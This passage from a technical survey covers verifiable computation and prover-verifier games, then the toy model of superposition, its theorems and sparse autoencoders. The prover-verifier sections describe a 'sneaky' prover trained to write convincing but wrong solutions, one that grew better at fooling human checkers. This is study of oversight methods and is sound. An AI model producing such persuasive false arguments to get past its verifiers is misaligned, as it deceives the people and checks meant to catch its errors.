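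Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol and tested it on a task from the 2018 debate experiment. As the oracle, they trained a classifier of the same design as that experiment's judge, which names a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation queries the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether the oracle names a given digit for a majority of them. The computations used from $2^8$ to $2^{26}$ views, or about 67 million at the largest size. The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, because the robustness stayed close to 0.31. If more than 31% of the answers must be wrong, the chance that 77 random checks miss every wrong answer is less than one in two trillion.

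The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the computation directly only above about seven million views, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation. The oracle in this test only looked up stored classifications, which takes almost no time, so these ratios would improve with a slower oracle. In a second test, on a hashing task without an oracle, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with a leading cryptographic proof system, and their prover was about twice as fast.

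This is a toy system, and it tested the resources the protocol needs more than its security. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, and no language model took part. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the majority was reasonably clear. They point out that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by looking at about 76 random views. The protocol becomes useful when the computation uses the answers in more complicated ways, such as choosing later questions based on earlier answers.

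### Training a model to prove its answers

The provers in these protocols follow a program that the designers wrote. Other researchers have trained neural networks to produce the evidence, in which case the guarantee depends on whether the verifier is fixed or also trained.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues took the first route in 2024 with self-proving models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the designers write the verifier by hand and that it checks every answer when the model gives it. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and adds that $212-159=53$. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide their difference, 53, so none can be larger.

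The soundness of this check doesn't depend on how training went. A badly trained model will often fail to prove its answers, but it can't prove a false one, because no such proof exists. Training affects only completeness, which here is the average rate at which the model gives both a correct answer and a valid proof on questions from a given distribution. The method requires an interactive proof that somebody already knows for the task, and nobody knows one for showing that legal advice is good.

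In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns as well. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed the idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The verifier tries to find the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while the prover tries to convince it of one particular answer, whether or not it is right. The prover's messages therefore help only as far as the verifier can check them.

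The outcome of the game depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the verifier has to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and the prover always argues that it does. If the verifier commits first, it can accept only messages that contain a satisfying assignment. The prover's best response is to send one whenever one exists, so the verifier is always right. If both choose at the same time, they can get stuck with the prover sending gibberish and the verifier ignoring it and guessing, since neither gains by changing alone. A prover that commits first might send gibberish on purpose. If most of the formulas are satisfiable, a verifier that learns nothing from the messages does best to say yes every time, which is the answer the prover argues for. Anil and colleagues compared several variants and favoured the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first.

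*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) unifies prover-verifier games and earlier protocols in one framework, in which a trusted but limited verifier learns to question one or more provers. It also introduces new protocols and tests them on two tasks: a small version of the graph isomorphism problem (deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels) and checking computer code with large language models.

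Both works study when an equilibrium of the game amounts to a valid proof system. In that case, no prover the game allows can convince the verifier of a false claim. During training, however, a verifier learns only from the provers it encounters, so its rule may have gaps that a later prover will exploit. The self-proving model doesn't have this problem because its verifier is fixed.

### What checkable answers cost

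Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) to make a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One prover model played two roles, earning reward as the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and as the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it rated as convincing. A solution whose correctness didn't match the role always earned less than one whose correctness did, however convincing it was.

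Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As the model's training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The training had made the helpful solutions easier for people to check, even though people took no part in it. But it had also produced a sneaky prover that was better at fooling people, who, unlike the verifier, had not been trained against it.

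Soundness in this experiment is also weaker than in an interactive proof, because it requires only that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues consider this enough because a developer needs protection only from the models it asks for answers. The developer would have to repeat the training for each more capable model.

The method made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference the legibility tax. A developer might not accept a loss of 20 percentage points for answers that are easier to read.

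Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then left it unchanged. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a smaller verifier would accept, without changing the final answer. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it received the true answer and wrote a convincing argument for a different one. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B and the verifier was a version of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, both of which were already old models in 2026.

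| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less convincing. The ordinary game's prover scored 35 percentage points below the solver, a much larger drop than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that another main cause of the low score could be that this prover had to write its checkable proof without working through the problem first.

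The verifier also seemed to improve. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator took longer to find arguments that fooled it. The helpful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

Kim and Lee also prove that the players in their game are in equilibrium with the verifier leading exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier and translator together are complete and sound. A translator is faithful if it always gives the solver's answer. The pair is complete if the verifier accepts every correct translation, and sound if it rejects every solution with a wrong answer. These conditions allow the solver to be wrong, provided the verifier then rejects the translation.

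The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, one that classifies every solution correctly. Such a verifier could look at the final answer and ignore the reasoning. A translator that wrote only "the answer is 12" would then meet all three conditions, so the theorem doesn't ensure that solutions at equilibrium are readable. If the game makes solutions more readable, that is because the real verifier is too weak to solve the problems alone and needs help from the text, but the theorem doesn't model this weakness. The theorem also assumes that a more convincing solution always earns more reward, but in training Kim and Lee penalised the helpful translator for an unusually convincing solution when the solver was wrong.

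Unlike DeepMind's debate training, both experiments used the true answers to decide which solutions earned reward. A developer can therefore use these prover-verifier games to train a model only on problems with known answers, and has to hope that the model will also write checkable solutions to problems whose answers aren't known.

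## The toy model of superposition and the theorems it prompted

Debate and interactive proofs test an AI system by questioning it. Researchers can also look inside the network and try to work out what it represents. A neural network is a series of layers of neurons. For every input, each neuron computes one number, its activation, so a layer of $d$ neurons turns the input into a point in $d$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of Martin Luther King in a sentence.

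Some neurons in vision models respond to exactly one feature, but many others respond to several unrelated things, especially in large language models. Researchers therefore can't list a network's features just by going through its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied a possible reason that neurons respond to several things. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

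Overlapping directions cause errors when several features are active at once. These errors are rare if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Features are often sparse in practice. For example, few sentences mention Martin Luther King, and most parts of a photograph contain no dog.

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition because they wanted to be able to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a complete list of the model's features would be a big step towards that, but superposition makes such a list hard to get. They also had trouble defining a feature. They settled on a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

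### Compressing a list and recovering it

The toy model avoids the problem of definition by taking the features as given. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature, and the number is zero if the feature is absent. The network compresses this list to $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

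The matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and column $w_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of $n$ adjustable numbers called biases. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of $w_i$ and $w_j$, which measures how much the two directions overlap. The inner product is zero if they are perpendicular and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

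Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs by computer. Each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error,

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. Give the features directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and set $b$ to zero. Any two directions then have an inner product of $-\tfrac12$:

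$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

- The input (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, −½, −½). ReLU removes the negative numbers, and the network recovers the input exactly.
- The input (1, 1, 0) becomes (½, ½, −1) and then (½, ½, 0). The network finds the right two features, but at half strength.
- The input (1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0), because the three directions cancel. The network can't tell it from an empty input.

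The network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the third. It would then recover (1, 1, 0) exactly but miss the third feature every time it appeared. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the others. The triangle has a squared error of ½ when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+p^3\cdot3=\tfrac32\,p^2(1+p).$$

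If the network ignores the third feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value, $p$, which gives an error of $p(1-p)$.

| Probability $p$ that a feature is active | Average error of the triangle | Average error when ignoring one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.160 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.250 |

The triangle's error is about a twelfth of the alternative's when features are rare, but larger than the alternative's when they are common. Both errors change smoothly with $p$, but the better arrangement switches abruptly at $p=1/3$. A trained network can also change its biases and the lengths of its directions, so it would switch at a different point.

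### What the experiments found

Elhage and colleagues saw such switches in trained networks. One experiment had five features of different importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as a pentagon.

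None of this happened in a network without the final ReLU, which represented only as many features as it had dimensions. The reason is clear when just one feature, $i$, is active at strength 1. The error this causes in another feature $j$ is

$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b_j)^2.$$

If the inner product is negative, ReLU turns it into zero and there is no error. A small positive one causes little error, because a negative bias can cancel some or all of it. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have positive inner products, so the networks that learned pentagons also learned negative biases. Without ReLU, negative inner products cause errors just as positive ones do.

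To map the switches, they trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second one was. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or put both features on the same line in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and roughly matched those calculated by comparing the errors of the three arrangements, as in the triangle example.

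A larger experiment had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i=\|w_i\|^4\Big/\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself, so a corner of the triangle gets $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$. The values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape, although the researchers had expected them to vary smoothly with sparsity.

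| Shape | Features | Dimensions they share | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network divided its 30 dimensions among many such shapes, which were perpendicular to one another and so didn't interfere. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how charged particles that repel each other settle on the surface of a sphere.

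Other experiments made the features unequal. When one feature in a pentagon became rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement put the other four in two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Features that always appeared together usually got perpendicular directions, and features that never appeared together got opposite ones.

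Superposition also made the networks easier to attack. If a feature's direction overlaps with those of many other features, an attacker can disturb that feature by making small changes to all the others. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition increased. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalising large activations during training, but the networks then made larger errors.

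They were cautious about applying this to real networks because they thought the shapes seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. In a 2023 follow-up from Anthropic, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues noted that the 2022 experiments were also restricted to unlimited data, so the networks could never memorise their training examples.

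### A familiar object in frame theory

Mathematicians were already studying matrices like $W$ as frames. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space and may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. It is tight if $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes it easy to rebuild any vector in the space from its inner products with the frame vectors. An equiangular tight frame, such as the triangle of three features, also has vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products all have the same absolute value.

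The largest inner product in a set of unit vectors, again ignoring sign, is called its coherence, $\mu$. A bound from the 1950s and 1970s limits how small it can be:

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

Equiangular tight frames are exactly the sets that reach this bound, so they are as close to perpendicular as $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be. For $n=3$ and $d=2$ the bound is ½, which the triangle reaches. Frame theorists had their own reasons to study these sets, which are connected to open problems in quantum information theory and combinatorics.

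The recovery step belongs to compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most entries are zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the connection by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions of the triangle. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) then land on the same point, so the point alone doesn't identify the colour. If every colour may use at most two of the three components, salmon is excluded and each point stands for only one colour. The point for (1, 1, 0) therefore contains enough information, in principle, to recover the input exactly, although the toy model's formula returns it at half strength.

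A frame theorist can understand the toy model from its one-line formula without knowing anything about language models. The formula also raises the question of how many features can be active before recovery fails, which experiments can't settle.

### How many active features can be recovered

Ivanitskiy and colleagues simplified the question by making every feature either 0 or 1 and asking only for support recovery, which means that $\hat x$ is non-zero in the same places as $x$. By this standard, the triangle succeeds on (1, 1, 0), since its output (½, ½, 0) is non-zero in the same two places. They expect support recovery to be a first step towards a theory of the errors themselves, as it was in compressed sensing.

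Their first theorem is about random inputs. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. For directions of length 1, they choose biases that make the output for feature $i$, before ReLU, equal to

$$\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right)+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)(x_j-p).$$

The term before the sum is ½ if the feature is active and −½ if it isn't. The sum is noise from the other features. As long as the noise is smaller than ½ for every feature, ReLU keeps the active ones and removes the rest. The noise terms are independent and average zero, so they mostly cancel. Using a standard inequality for such sums, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds with high probability for up to about $d/\log n$ active features if the frame is tight and its coherence is low.

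The other theorems cover every input with at most $k$ active features. For example, in an equiangular tight frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, the inner product of any two different vectors is 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature receives at most 3/7. An active one receives 1 from itself and loses at most 2/7 to the other two, which leaves at least 5/7. Any threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 therefore separates active features from inactive ones. If four features are active, an inactive feature can receive 4/7 and an active one can fall to $1-3/7=4/7$, so no threshold works for every input and the limit is three. The frame can still recover more features for particular inputs, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example with six.

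For equiangular tight frames of real numbers with $n>d+1$, they prove that the exact limit is

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac12\left\lceil\sqrt{\frac{d(n-1)}{n-d}}\right\rceil\right\rfloor,$$

where the inner brackets round up and the outer ones round down. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this is about $\tfrac12\sqrt d$. For a matrix of random numbers, their guarantee is weaker than this by a factor that grows slowly with $n$.

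The random and worst-case limits differ because of the signs. With inner products of size about $1/\sqrt d$, the noise from $k$ randomly chosen features is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, because positive and negative terms cancel. If all the terms have the same sign, it is $k/\sqrt d$. The table compares the two limits for frames that reach the coherence bound, allowing the random case a 1% chance of failure. (It ignores whether a frame of exactly that size exists.)

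| Dimensions $d$ | Features $n$ | Guaranteed for random inputs, on average | Limit for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 70 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | about 6,200 | 707 |

With 10,000 dimensions, the theorem for random inputs gives no advantage, even though $d/\log n$ grows much faster than $\sqrt d$. This reflects the proof more than the network, because the guarantee is cautious and recovery may succeed with more active features than it covers. Still, the formulas can't be used to estimate the capacity of a network of that size without accounting for the constants.

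Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a test that works for any $W$. For each feature, the test adds up its $k$ largest positive inner products with the others and the absolute values of its $k-1$ most negative ones. Every input with up to $k$ active features is recoverable if and only if each total is less than the squared length of the feature's direction. For the triangle, the total is ½ at $k=2$ and 1 at $k=3$, so the limit is two active features. A computer can run this test quickly, whereas the usual condition in compressed sensing is hard to check.

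Proving the exact limit required a new fact about frames. The worst case occurs only if some feature has enough positive and enough negative inner products, and nobody had shown that this always happens. The proof shows that in an equiangular tight frame with $n>d+1$, at most one vector can have a very lopsided mix of signs among its inner products. In the 50-vector frame, all the other vectors have at least 12 positive and 12 negative inner products out of 49. The argument uses a known link between these frames and a type of highly regular graph. Reversing some of the vectors can make all of one vector's inner products positive, and the link then fixes how many negative ones each of the other vectors must have. Two lopsided vectors would contradict that count. A frame theorist could use this result without knowing anything about neural networks.

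### Jumps between polygons

The switches described so far are changes in the best arrangement as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues also saw sudden changes during training. The error stayed level for a while, then dropped as the features moved to a new arrangement. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies these changes with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks.

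In a toy model with six features and two dimensions, where only one feature is active at a time, the average error has an exact formula. Regular polygons with four to eight corners are provably critical points, where the error has zero slope and training can stall.

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting of the network's parameters, given the training data. With $N$ training examples, most of the probability lies near the arrangement with the lowest value of

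$$N L+\lambda\log N+c,$$

where $L$ is the arrangement's average error, $c$ is roughly constant, and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. The coefficient measures complexity. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters changes the error.

| Arrangement | Average error $L$ | Complexity $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 0.0687 | 7 |
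| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

In the pentagon, the three numbers that set the ignored feature's direction and bias can vary within limits without affecting the error. The hexagon fixes them, which adds 3/2 to $\lambda$. With little data, the pentagon's lower complexity outweighs its higher error, but $N$ grows faster than $\log N$, so the hexagon's lower error eventually outweighs its higher complexity. The formula predicts the change at about 600 examples, and when Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled from the actual probability distribution, they found it between 600 and 700.

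Their evidence about ordinary training is less direct. The error levelled off at values that match the polygons and their variants, and the estimated complexity rose whenever the error fell. But they never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the change that the theory predicted so well. They hypothesize that each jump in training has a counterpart in the Bayesian distribution, but acknowledge that the two kinds of jump need not correspond.

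### Which shapes form, and how many features fit

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find shapes such as triangles and pairs in a matrix $W$ whose columns are in no particular order. Its example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. Shuffling the columns reorders the entries of $W^\top W$ and hides the two groups, but leaves $F=WW^\top$ unchanged.

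In this example, $F$ multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the line by 2. The plane and the line are called eigenspaces of $F$, and the multipliers are their eigenvalues. If a feature's direction has length 1 and lies in a single eigenspace, its share of a dimension is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the toy model's features use up all the capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. This accounts for the polygons and other shapes found in the earlier experiments. $F$ can be calculated for any weight matrix, but the theorem is about the toy model.

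These shapes are easiest to study when only a few features share a few dimensions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally important features and varied the number of dimensions (the width). With few dimensions, the network represented some features well and left out the rest, although in the basic setting nothing distinguished one feature from another. As the width increased, the network represented a larger share of the features, and at a critical width it represented them all. At every width they tested, it represented more features than it had dimensions.

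Their explanation compares the costs of leaving a feature out and including it. Leaving it out causes an error that doesn't depend on the width. Including it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the width increases. If $E$ features are active on average, the costs balance at a width proportional to

$$E\log\frac nE.$$

Compressed sensing needs about the same number of measurements to recover a list with $E$ non-zero entries. The result also fits the recovery theorem for random inputs, in which $d$ dimensions are enough for about $d/\log n$ active features. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that a network starts to leave some features unrepresented at about the width where a single threshold can no longer separate active from inactive features.

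Above the critical width, the error falls in inverse proportion to the width, while below it extra width reduces the error much less. If some features are more common than others, the common ones get more space and the rare ones are included last, so the critical width is larger. The analysis approximates interference as random noise and so is not a proof, but its predictions agreed well with the trained networks.

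### Computing with overlapping features

Because storing features and reading them back involves little computation, Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, this time with inputs between −1 and 1. An ordinary solution uses two neurons for each feature, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. In a network with 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron handled a single feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons handled several at once, until all of them did. The network could then compute approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

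One trick they found in the weights was for two features to share a neuron unequally. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-\tfrac12x_2)$ and sends half the result to output 1 and twice the result to output 2. If $x_2=-1$ and $x_1=0$, the neuron's value is ½, so output 2 correctly receives 1 and output 1 wrongly receives ¼. If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 wrongly receives 4. Another neuron then subtracts a large amount from output 2 whenever $x_1$ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. Feature 1 therefore gets almost no interference, and the network has to correct only the errors in feature 2.

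The experiment shows that such computation is possible but doesn't establish its limits. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe one limit, which Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó proved in 2026. When one matrix encodes the features and the same or a different matrix reads them out without a threshold, some interference is unavoidable. Using the same tight frame for both steps minimizes it. The limit doesn't rule out identifying exactly which features are active, because a threshold can remove small amounts of interference.

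### What the proofs assume

In all these results, researchers specify the features in advance. The recovery test requires knowing the matrix $W$, and the experimenters know which features are active because they generated the inputs. In a real network, researchers can observe the activations but don't know how many features there are or their directions. They have to estimate both, for example with sparse autoencoders, and have no known answer to check the estimates against.

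The theorem for random inputs also assumes that the features are independent, because otherwise the noise might not cancel. In photographs of animals, for example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model represents such features in perpendicular directions when possible, which might reduce the interference, but the theorem doesn't cover features that aren't independent. The worst-case theorems don't assume independence, but in very large networks their guarantees hold for far fewer active features.

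Another assumption is that each feature is a single direction. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a network may represent the days of the week in a shared subspace because their order matters. The overlap between Monday and Tuesday would then carry information, and a theory that treats all overlap as noise would leave that information out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues accept that some features have more complicated geometry, but expect sparse combinations of directions to describe parts of it.

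The toy model of storage has a single compressed layer and only has to reproduce its input. In a deep network, the next layer would have to work with the previous layer's errors, such as two features at half strength. The theorems don't cover how errors build up over many layers. The recovery theorems also don't show that training would find the matrices they describe. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of $n$ and $d$ (there is none with four vectors in the plane), so a trained network can usually only approximate one.

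On the four-step scale, the experiments are toy systems and the recovery theorems are theorems only. But researchers can use the toy model to test new methods of analysis, however closely it resembles a real network, because the right answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The method should find one mechanism for each column of $W$. Anthropic was still using toy models in July 2025, when *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly) studied a side effect of superposition that makes it hard to extend an explanation of a model's behaviour on one example to its behaviour in general.

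## Superposition in trained language models

The toy model suggests a way to read a real network. If a layer's activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, a program given enough activations should be able to find those directions. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built such a program, the sparse autoencoder, and most of what is known about superposition in language models comes from it. That evidence bears differently on three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that superposition happens in real models, that it takes the form the toy model predicts, and that knowing about it makes AI systems safer.

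### From the toy model to a tool

Anthropic researchers first tried to train networks without superposition. They eliminated it by forcing nearly all of a network's neurons to be inactive on any given input, but gave up on this approach because single neurons still responded to several unrelated things (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*).

In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together. The correct next word is different for each feature. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word correctly and otherwise has to spread its prediction over three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always spreads its prediction over two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language models train on this kind of loss, so training favours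 the neuron that responds to two features. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore not proof of superposition.

Bricken and colleagues then left the language model as it was and trained a second network on its activations. For an activation vector $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+c_i),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of learned feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $e_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are other adjustable numbers. There are usually many more learned features than neurons. In Anthropic's 2024 version, training reduces the average of

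$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $h$. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

In the colour example, dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point, so either would reconstruct it perfectly. The penalty is ⅓λ for dark red and 7/3 λ for salmon pink, so the autoencoder represents the point as dark red, which has only one active feature.

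Training goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record one layer's activations at each token.
2. Compute the strengths $f_i$ for a batch of these activations.
3. Rebuild the activations from the directions and work out the loss.
4. Adjust all the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeat with new activations.
5. Every so often, look for features that have stopped activating, and reset them to match activations that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

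Researchers then guess what each learned feature means by reading the texts that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder is a weak algorithm for finding these combinations of directions. Finding the sparsest exact combination is NP-hard in general, but stronger approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several and kept the sparse autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder has a structure similar to a layer of the model, so it should be about as good at recovering features.

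### Anthropic's results in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 experiment used a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable, and that some features did not correspond to any single neuron.

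They also looked for a simple number that would show whether an autoencoder had worked, but found none satisfactory. Much of the later dispute comes from having no known correct answer to check an autoencoder's results against.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through the network. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

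| Learned features | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Changing the strength of such features changed the model's behaviour in related ways. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the model uses the direction.

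Other features responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, since a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone. They had also picked their four worked examples for being easy to interpret. This work reaches the third step of the four-step scale, real language models. It used the exact model that customers were using, but as a research subject.

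### Whether the directions belong to the model

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent between runs than those using TopK, a popular alternative that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

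The other 70% still reflect some structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each learned feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' success in rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Each unstable feature had little effect, and many responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they reflected structure that did reappear across runs. In an artificial test, the autoencoders recovered the right low-dimensional subspace each time but divided it into different directions.

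If some features aren't single directions, we would expect different autoencoders to list different features for the same model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found concepts of time arranged in circles. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with four directions and another with five. Both could reconstruct the circle well, but their lists of features would differ.

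The measured number of features can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained autoencoders of increasing size on small networks whose task had a known, limited number of meaningful features. The measured number levelled off when the penalty was strong enough, but kept growing when it was weak, because the autoencoder was splitting single features into ever finer pieces. Anthropic's researchers chose the figure of 34 million, so it is little evidence of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet had.

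Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a worse result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but it is the only setting where anyone can check the recovered features against the true ones.

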